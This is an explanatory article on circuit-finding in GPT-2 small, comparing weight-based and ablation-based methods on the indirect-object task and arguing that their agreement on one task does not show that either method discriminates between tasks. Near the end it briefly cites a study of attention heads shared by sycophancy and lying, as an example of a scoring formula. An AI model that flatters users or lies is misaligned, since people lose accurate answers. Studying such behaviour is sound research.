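# Testing circuit-finding methods against unrelated circuits

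## Circuits, ablation and the indirect object task

A circuit is a set of a neural network's components, or of connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a given task. Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. Some methods analyze the model's weights without running it on the task. Others switch off parts of the model and measure how its output changes. When a method of each kind picks out the same parts, the agreement seems to confirm both.

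GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour mostly by intervening on the model as it ran. Among other parts, they found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output and two that suppress it. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) introduced MAPS, which uses only the model's weights. It classified the same three heads as name-copying and the same two as name-suppressing.

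This agreement is decent evidence that those five heads copy or suppress names. It is much weaker evidence that either method can find the circuit for this task in particular, because heads that turn up for every task would produce the same agreement. MAPS also credited each of the five with a great many relations other than name copying. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the tempting inference that a new method has found the correct circuit if its circuit overlaps highly with a known one. Judging that inference takes some knowledge of what the parts are, what switching them off involves, and how researchers identified the known circuit.

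### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of the earlier layers. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

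Attention heads move information from one position to another, and nothing else in the model does. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. The usual label gives the layer and then the head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Each head does two separable things. Its query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends: it gives a score to each pair of positions, and a softmax over those scores yields the attention pattern $A$. Its output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head carries over once it attends there. Leaving out normalisation, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

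$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. Neither matrix changes after training, so one can study both without any prompt. This is where weight-based methods start. They may look for what a head's output-value matrix copies, or compare the subspaces that two heads' weights span, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does.

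After its heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the stream at each position separately.

For circuit-finding, it helps to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output logits. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output forms part of the second's input. Because all outputs go into a shared stream, every node has an edge to every later node. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. All but 1,171 end at an attention head, since each head has three inputs (query, key and value) that count separately. A circuit is a subgraph, which a method may return as a list of nodes or edges.

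### A task as pairs of prompts

"Completing sentences about Mary and John" is too loose a description to experiment on. In practice a task consists of pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, plus a score. The example above belongs to the indirect object identification (IOI) task. "John" is the subject, "Mary" is the indirect object, and the right continuation is the name that is not the subject of the last clause. To make the corrupted partner, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name:

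- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to"

On the clean prompt, the model gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". On the corrupted prompt, the two names are about equally likely because nothing singles out either one. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 clean prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, and the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

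Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference, unlike the probability of the right answer, cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as the effect of a component that makes any name more likely to come next. It is also close to linear in what each component adds to the residual stream, so partial contributions show up. However, an intervention that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

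The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components an experiment can detect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swap in the other name, giving "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. A name still occurs twice in that prompt, so a component that detects only whether a name is repeated behaves the same on both prompts, and the experiment misses it. If "Sally" is swapped in instead, no name is repeated and the experiment can detect that component.

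### Switching components off, and putting them back

To ablate a component is to overwrite its activation, the vector it would normally output, with something uninformative. There are three common choices.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. An average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, often the corrupted partner.

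The choice of ablation method can change how faithful a circuit appears. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the published IOI circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring faithfulness, roughly the share of task performance that survives. For the same heads, faithfulness was 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling from three-name prompts.

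Activation patching is the general technique of copying activations from one run into another, and it works in two directions. One can run the model on the clean prompt and insert a component's activation from the corrupted run, to see whether the answer breaks. This is noising, another name for resample ablation with the corrupted partner, and it tests whether the component was necessary. Or one can run the corrupted prompt and insert the clean activation, to see whether the answer comes back. This is denoising, and it tests whether the component is sufficient. Zhang and Nanda scale the result as

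$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If the clean logit difference is 3.56, the corrupted one is 0, and restoring a single head brings it to 0.89, that head scores 0.25.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B are both intact. Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one has no effect, because the other is still intact. A method that ablates components one at a time will miss both A and B in this second arrangement, which also occurs in the IOI circuit.

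### The circuit of Wang and colleagues

The circuit has 26 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues sort into seven classes. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", store information about the preceding "John" |
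| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repeat by that route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, relay the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
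| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over name moving after ablation of the name movers |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of patching. To measure how directly one head affects the logits, they ran the model on an IOI prompt, held all other heads at their ordinary values, and gave the chosen head its value from a three-name prompt. The change could then reach the output only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cut the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Next they searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then searched for heads that affect the values those four read and found the duplicate token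 and induction heads. Finally, they found the previous token heads through their effect on the induction heads' keys.

Wang and colleagues also checked what the heads at each step do. For the name movers, they took the residual stream at a name token just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. All three name movers passed the test on more than 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. This test comes close to reading the weights. Path patching had put the three heads in the circuit, but a later weight-based method that searches for name-copying heads is searching for a property these heads were already known to have, so the five-out-of-five agreement is less of a coincidence than it first appears.

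The IOI circuit was also found partly by hand. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one by one, using the swapped-name corruption and logit difference. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, but they recovered only one of the three name movers. They concluded that path patching and extensive manual inspection had both been necessary to find the circuit.

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout. Ablating all of them except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model now gives "John" the higher logit. The 26 heads do the task only with the MLPs in place. The first MLP is a special case because, according to Zhang and Nanda, it strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

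The 26-head circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is ablated. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler version with 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the weaker duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was about 0.1 from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. To distinguish the two circuits, they had to remove further heads from both circuit and model and compare the resulting logit differences. The 26-head circuit matched the model better than the 13-head version when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. A greedy search still found sets whose removal left the 26-head circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, so the published circuit is incomplete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

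### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the indirect object to the output, and the negative name movers were suppressing it less. The eight backup heads are those outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the ablation, a selection Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four are more mixed.

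Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, had made the model robust to losing parts, but they left the mechanism open. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that nothing switches on after ablation. Instead, later heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and ablation lifts this opposition. The researchers varied the strength of the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 instead of removing it, and measured ten heads in later layers. In seven of the ten, the head's contribution to the right answer rose in nearly a straight line as the signal weakened. The effect is very uneven, with negative name mover 10.7 having a slope seven times that of the next head. Four of the seven are backup heads from the list above, but two other heads on that list, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The evidence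 is suggestive because it covers only ten heads in one model, and the held-out measurements fit a smooth curve but do not show that it must be a straight line.

Whichever account is right, backup heads make it harder to compare methods. An ablation-based method that removes one head at a time will underrate the name movers, because other heads make up much of the loss. It is also unlikely to select the backup heads, which contribute little while the name movers are working. A weight-based method may well select them, since a head's ability to copy names is in its weights whether or not the model is using it. Two sound methods could therefore disagree about eight of the 26 heads.

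### Why this task became the standard

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing IOI. The right answer is a single token, which is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier studies provide results to compare with. GPT-2 small also takes little compute to run. Most importantly, researchers can check their results against a known circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature and validates six algorithms by comparing their top-scoring heads with the published classes. *IBCircuit* (2026), which presents a new circuit-finding method, uses IOI and one other previously studied task for fair comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places the circuit among the works that extended this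 kind of analysis to language models.

The circuit's familiarity makes it a weaker test of new methods. Each new method that reports agreement with the 26 heads has been checked against the same answer for the same task in the same small model, and its designers knew that answer in advance. Language models can recall it too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts and lists head numbers from memory, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

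## Finding circuits from weights and finding them by ablation

An ablation-based method takes its task from the prompts, so changing the prompts changes the task. A weight-based method uses no prompts, so its scores are the same whatever the task, and the person interpreting the scores links them to a task.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score to estimate how much of an earlier head's output a later head reads. The later head can read it through its queries (as name movers do from S-inhibition heads), its keys (as induction heads do from previous token heads) or its values (as S-inhibition heads do from duplicate token heads).

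Let $W$ be the earlier head's output-value matrix, and let $W'$ be the matrix through which the later head reads the stream. For values, $W'$ is the later head's output-value matrix. For keys it is the query-key matrix, and for queries the transpose of that matrix. The score is

$$\mathrm{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\lVert W'W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F \,\lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head ignores, the product is zero and so is the score. Dividing by the two separate norms removes the overall size of the matrices.

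The score gave readable results in toy models, but not in GPT-2 small. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs that included a random head.

A small example shows one reason. Suppose the earlier head writes in two perpendicular directions, $a$ with strength 10 and $b$ with strength 1, and the later head reads $a$ with strength 10 and a third perpendicular direction $c$ with strength 1. The product has norm 100 and each matrix has norm $\sqrt{101}$, so the score is 100/101, or 0.99. If the later head instead reads $c$ with strength 10 and $b$ with strength 1, the heads still share one direction out of two, but the score drops to 1/101, about 0.01. If $b$ carries the information that a name is repeated, that connection barely shows in the score. Two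 heads in GPT-2 small that shared all 64 of their directions at equal strength would score only 0.125, because the score approaches 1 only when a single direction dominates both matrices.

The score also depends on how the weights are written down. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira test this in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, using a standard clean-up of the weights that leaves the model's output unchanged. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, long applied this clean-up by default. They listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads each for queries, keys and values, 60 in all, before and after the clean-up. Only 16 pairs appeared in both lists. Before the clean-up, 20 of the 60 pairs included a head with a known role in the IOI task, and afterwards only nine did. Two teams could therefore compute the same score on the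 same model and reach different conclusions about how well it matches the circuit.

### Splitting heads into singular components

Merullo and colleagues kept the formula and applied it to smaller pieces. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones,

$$W = \sum_{i} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

in which component $i$ reads the single direction $v_i$ and writes the single direction $u_i$ with strength $s_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such components. Scoring each one separately against the later head removes the problem in the example above, because the denominator now contains only that component's own strength. The component that writes $b$ scores 0.10 and the component that writes $a$ scores zero, so the weak shared direction stands out.

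In the real model, the third component of S-inhibition head 8.6 has a composition score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also has one dominant component, and duplicate token head 3.0 connects to the S-inhibition heads through two components. Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier between previous token heads and induction heads, so the decomposition helps with queries and values but not with keys in the case they examined.

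They then checked that these components matter when the model runs by measuring how much more attention head 9.9 pays to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the highest-scoring component of one S-inhibition head generally lowered this measure by 7 to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. In another experiment, they kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. The measure fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components that the composition score had picked out, and to 0.04 when they kept the strongest components instead. The strongest part of these heads is therefore not the part that carries the signal, which helps explain why the undivided score misses it.

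Merullo and colleagues also report finding much of the IOI circuit "directly from the weights". They started from one component of head 7.9 and looked for heads that connect strongly to it in either direction. Heads from the published circuit visibly stood out, far more clearly than they did without the decomposition. But Wang and colleagues' interventions had already identified head 7.9 as part of the circuit, so Merullo and colleagues used the weights only to find the heads connected to it.

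A search starting from name mover 9.9 also found four heads outside the published circuit, 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3, with components that connect strongly to it. Head 8.3 has the strongest connection, yet deleting the relevant component changed the attention measure on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suggest that head 8.3 marks earlier words that could plausibly continue the text, such as "pork" after "I am eating". Its attention fits this account, but their attempts to steer head 9.9 with it gave inconsistent results. A strong connection in the weights can therefore be real and still play almost no part in the task under study.

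### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues discard strengths altogether and compare only directions. Each of a head's query, key, value and output matrices spans a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. To compare two subspaces, one takes the unit vector in each that lies closest to the other and records the angle between them. One then repeats the step among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are 64 angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{64}$, known as the principal angles. The projection kernel is

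$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones.

For example, two planes in three-dimensional space meet in a line, so the first angle is 0 and contributes 1. If the planes are tilted 60 degrees apart, the second angle contributes $\cos^2 60^\circ = 0.25$, for a total of 1.25. In the earlier example with directions $a$, $b$ and $c$, the heads share one of two directions in both cases, so the kernel is 1 in both, but the composition score is 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other. The kernel is also above zero for unrelated subspaces, with an expected value of about 5.3 for random subspaces of GPT-2 small's dimensions.

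To measure a connection through queries, the kernel compares the earlier head's output matrix with the later head's query matrix. The composition score also uses the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's key matrix. The kernel is also much more stable: 57 of its top 60 pairs remained after the clean-up that replaced most of the composition score's list. Its drawback is that it counts a direction a head barely uses as much as the head's main one.

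Some of the strongest links in GPT-2 small match the published IOI circuit. For example, S-inhibition head 8.10 connects through queries to name mover 9.6 and to backup heads 10.1 and 10.6. The kernel is also high between previous token heads and induction heads, where Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component. These heads may share many directions instead of one or two, which would explain both findings. However, the most connected head in the diagram is 4.7, which is outside the IOI circuit and mostly attends to its own position.

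### Patching edges and estimating the effect

An ablation-based search can apply noising to one edge at a time. The input to node $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so the search tests the edge from $u$ to $v$ by replacing only $u$'s term in that sum with $u$'s output on the corrupted prompt. If the task score changes by more than a chosen threshold, the search adds the edge to the circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one on 1,000 prompt pairs takes over 32 million patched runs.

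Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from gradients. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. $L$ is a loss, here the negative of the task score, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. The first factor is how far patching would move the input, and the second is how fast the loss changes as the input moves. Suppose the output is a single number that patching would move from 2 to 0, and the gradient is −0.5. The estimated change in loss is then $(0-2)\times(-0.5) = 1$, which means patching would lower the task score by 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair yield a score for every edge.

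The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt. It fails when the loss is flat at that point but changes further along. Suppose the task score rises one-for-one with the edge's value until the value reaches 1, then levels off, and patching would again move the value from 2 to 0. Patching would lower the score by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero.

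Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, a technique for averaging the gradient along a path between two inputs. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradients:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They found five steps to be enough. If the edge's value in the example moves evenly along the path, the five gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4 and the score is 0.8, close to the true value of 1. The extra steps also permit losses that EAP cannot use. For instance, one may want to measure how far patching shifts the model's whole output distribution, but on the clean prompt that shift is at its minimum of zero and its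 gradient vanishes.

To turn edge scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search to add edges until they reach a chosen number, then remove any node left without an incoming or outgoing connection. They rank edges by absolute score so that the circuit can include edges that work against the right answer. Both gradient methods approximate patching one edge at a time, so they share its difficulty with backup heads. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier work in which EAP recovered most of the components in manually found circuits, but they prefer to judge circuits by faithfulness. EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits than EAP on many tasks, even though the circuits from both methods overlap highly with the reference circuits.

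### Comparing activations with the answer

Some methods belong to neither family. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, run the model on the task's prompts but score components by the direction of their activations. They first feed in each of two competing answers, such as "Mary" and "John", as a prompt of its own and subtract the resulting final-layer vectors. The difference $\Delta r$ is the direction that separates the two answers. Next they run the clean and corrupted prompts and record how much each component's internal output changes, $\Delta o_c$. With $W_c$ as the matrix that carries this output into the residual stream, the component's score is

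$$S_c = \left\langle \Delta o_c,\ \frac{W_c^\top \Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert} \right\rangle .$$

A component scores highly if the change from one prompt to the other pushes the stream towards the right answer.

Saurez and colleagues describe the method as free of gradients and causal interventions. That is true of the component scores, but the edge scores use small-scale patching. To divide the credit for a head among its queries, keys and values, they run the head on all eight mixtures of clean and corrupted inputs. The procedure also considers only the last token position and ignores layer normalisation.

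The evidence that this method agrees with the gradient methods is mostly indirect. On an IOI prompt, Saurez and colleagues show that their scores and EAP-IG highlight the same heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 small, but they give no overlap figure. They mainly compare how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the full model's performance, and two circuits can perform alike without containing the same parts. The circuits do perform somewhat similarly. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average gap from the full model's performance is 0.06 for their method and 0.03 for both EAP and EAP-IG. Across eleven combinations of model and task, their method's gap is larger than EAP-IG's in all eleven and larger than EAP's in seven.

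### Recovering the IOI heads from weights

Yamagiwa and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison between weight scores and the IOI circuit. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as relevant to the task and ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by each score. At any point in a ranking, precision is the share of heads in the pairs so far that are labelled, and recall is the share of the 36 labelled heads that those pairs include. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of all heads that are labelled, 0.25 here.

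The researchers repeated the test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two other small language models. The columns of the table give the connection between the earlier head's output and the later head's queries, keys or values.

| Model | Score | Queries | Keys | Values | Mean | Share of heads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.25 |
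| GPT-2 small | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.25 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.268 | 0.11 |
| BLOOM-560M | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.141 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.251 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.190 | 0.12 |

In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel does nearly twice as well as chance for queries and keys, but only slightly better than chance for values. The composition score does no better than a random ranking for queries and values. The kernel also beats chance in BLOOM and Qwen. Its raw figures are lower in those models, but so is the share of heads with labels. Relative to that share, its mean is about 2.3 times chance in BLOOM and 2.1 times in Qwen, compared with about 1.6 times in GPT-2 small.

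What the result shows depends on where the labels came from. For GPT-2 small, 24 of the 36 labels come from Wang and colleagues, who identified heads largely by intervening on the model. Yamagiwa and colleagues added the other 12 after running the model on random token sequences, each repeated once, and measuring which heads attend to the previous token, to a duplicate or to the token after a duplicate. They added labels to heads in the top ten for previous-token and induction behaviour that didn't already have one. Some of these were weak cases. Head 4.11 scores 0.99 as a previous token head, while the tenth head on the list scores 0.33. They also replaced duplicate token head 0.10 with head 0.5, which showed the behaviour more strongly.

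The resulting set contains 22 of the 26 heads in the published circuit and 14 others, so the Jaccard index is only 22/40, or 0.55. A third of the labels describe how heads behave on random text unrelated to names. A weight score that picks out previous token and induction heads is therefore credited for them here, whether or not it detects anything specific to indirect objects. In BLOOM, 14 of the 44 labels also come from measurements on random tokens, as do 15 of the 41 in Qwen.

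The test also gives credit for finding heads, not the connections between them. Two labelled heads can raise a ranking's precision even if they never interact in the circuit. Some interactions that Wang and colleagues reported are missing even from the kernel's top 30 links for each pairing. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they used only IOI annotations and that the composition score may capture relationships those annotations leave out. They recommend testing on other tasks with known circuits, such as choosing an end year later than the start year or completing the documentation of a Python function.

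### How the measure changes the answer

The projection kernel and the composition score agree closely over all pairs, but hardly at all among the top-ranked ones. Over all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, their rank correlations are 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations are −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. Part of this drop comes from selecting pairs this way, which removes those that are low on both scores but keeps those that are high on one and may be much lower on the other. Still, circuits are built from the top-ranked pairs, so two scores can give quite different circuits even if they agree on which thousands of pairs are unimportant.

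Which method scores higher also depends on the accuracy measure. In a second test, Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how well the similarity of two heads' weights predicts that both belong to the same class, such as induction heads. In Qwen, the composition score has a higher ROC-AUC (the probability that a random same-class pair ranks above a random other pair) than the projection kernel, 0.804 to 0.781, but a lower PR-AUC, 0.005 to 0.032. The two measures can give different rankings of the methods because same-class pairs are rare. Only 36 of the 56,280 pairs are induction pairs, so a method can order most pairs sensibly and still put few correct ones near the top.

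In GPT-2 small, which method scores best depends on the metric. Linear CKA, a general-purpose measure of similarity between matrices, has a lower mean PR-AUC than the projection kernel, 0.356 against 0.395. But when we take the top 20 pairs each for queries, keys and values, 51 of Linear CKA's 60 pairs include a labelled head, compared with 42 for the kernel. Linear CKA's top pairs are concentrated in the late layers, and so are the labelled heads, which make up 13 of the 36 heads in the last three layers. A bias toward late layers would therefore produce some of this agreement without any information about the task. In Qwen, Linear CKA's mean PR-AUC is 0.092, below chance.

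Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, part of a website that proposes standards of evidence for interpretability, reports almost no overlap (a Jaccard index of about 0) between the components that a weight classifier selected and those that EAP selected. It does not state the task, the model or the components. According to the site's *B09 — Weight Classifier*, the classifier is trained on circuits that EAP, other activation-based methods or manual work had already identified. It learns to predict whether a head belongs to a circuit from features of the head's weights, such as their norms and effective rank.

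The classifier is therefore not independent of the methods it is compared with, which makes an overlap near zero surprising. Even two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.1. The sets may have been very small, the classifier may have learned little, or the two lists may have contained different kinds of components. The website's reference table also attributes one paper to two different groups of authors, so its figures need checking. Mechanistic Validity allows that one method may be flawed, that the two may respond to different real properties, or that the definition of the circuit may be too loose. Choosing between these explanations would require the two lists of components.

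## Why agreement on one circuit does not show that a method discriminates

When a weight-based method and an ablation-based method pick out much the same heads for the IOI task, it is tempting to conclude that both have found the IOI circuit. Mechanistic Validity sets out the reasoning in *F03 — Convergent Validity*. If both kinds of score identify the heads that matter for a task, their rankings should correlate, and a high correlation means that circuit importance is real and not an artefact of one method. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

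1. The two methods are independent.
2. They return much the same components for task T.
3. Independent methods would be very unlikely to agree this closely by accident.
4. Therefore, both methods have detected the circuit for T.

The premise that the methods are unlikely to agree by accident is usually true, and a short calculation can confirm it. But it rules out only coincidence. Both methods could also pick the same components for a reason unrelated to T, and they would then agree just as well on any other task. Mechanistic Validity acknowledges that convergence could reflect a shared bias. The conclusion also needs evidence from a second task, which none of the premises mentions, because a method that detects the circuit for T should return something different when the model performs a different task.

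### Two task-blind methods that agree

Suppose two methods each pick 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random. Each head on one list has a 26/144 chance of being on the other, so the lists share 26 × 26/144 = 4.7 heads on average. Together they contain 52 − 4.7 = 47.3 different heads, which gives a Jaccard index of 4.7/47.3 = 0.10.

Now suppose that 40 of the 144 heads are important in general, so that ablating any of them harms the model on most text, and that they also stand out in the weights. Whatever the task, each method draws its 26 heads at random from these 40. The two lists now share 26 × 26/40 = 16.9 heads on average, a Jaccard index of 0.48. Random lists from all 144 heads share 17 or more only about once in a billion tries, so a researcher who tests this overlap against chance will get a highly significant result. But neither method has used any information about indirect objects.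 The average overlap would be the same if both methods were applied to a different task, or if one were applied to IOI and the other to arithmetic.

The smaller the pool, the closer the agreement:

| Heads that both methods draw from | Shared heads, on average | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 4.7 | 0.10 |
| 72 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 16.9 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 0.76 |
| 26 | 26 | 1.00 |

In the last row, both methods return the same list for every task, so they agree perfectly but can't distinguish one task from another.

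Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa, as Mechanistic Validity recommends, does not help. Kappa is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, where $a$ is the share of heads on which the methods agree (both include the head or both leave it out) and $c$ is the share expected by chance. Mechanistic Validity counts anything above 0.6 as substantial convergence. The task-blind pair scores 0.57 with a pool of 40 heads and 0.61 with a pool of 38. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated lists, but these lists are related because they draw on the same pool.

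The composition score and the projection kernel are both task-blind, so even if their top-ranked connections resemble the IOI circuit, that cannot show that either score distinguishes IOI from other tasks. The ablation-based method in the same comparison may discriminate well or badly, but we cannot determine which from its agreement with a fixed list on one task.

### What could draw two methods to the same heads

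The pool of 40 heads is invented, but several features of real models and of research practice could have the same effect.

Some heads are hubs, which connect strongly to many other heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how often they are the strongest partner of heads in other layers. Their top-five lists include head 4.7, which is outside the IOI circuit, but also previous token head 4.11 and S-inhibition head 8.10, which are both inside it. A weight-based method that favours well-connected heads would therefore recover part of the IOI circuit for reasons unrelated to names. Searches that run the model can also keep returning the same parts. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different relations found different sets of heads, but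 the sets repeatedly included a strong component that worked across different kinds of relations.

Depth can have a similar effect. Half of the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit are in the last three layers, which contain only a quarter of the model's heads. A method that returned 26 heads at random from those three layers would share 9.4 heads with the published circuit on average, twice as many as if it chose from the whole model. Late layers are close to the output, so an ablation-based method may favour them on many tasks. A weight-based score may favour some layers because of how it is calculated. For example, the hub rankings of Yamagiwa and colleagues put heads in layer 1 at a disadvantage, since only the heads in layer 0 can send anything to them.

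The size of a head's weights can also enter scores that seem to measure activity. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads common to sycophancy and lying, scores each head by

$$w = \lVert W_O(\bar v^{+} - \bar v^{-})\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are the head's average value outputs on two contrasting sets of prompts and $W_O$ is its output matrix. Suppose two heads respond equally to the contrast, but one has an output matrix that makes everything three times as long. That head gets three times the score, and it has the same advantage on every task. A weight-based method that uses norms, as the weight classifier in the previous section does, could favour the same head. Large weights may well make a head more influential, but they do not tie it to a particular task. The paper does not rely on this score alone, and requires a head to meet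 three further criteria.

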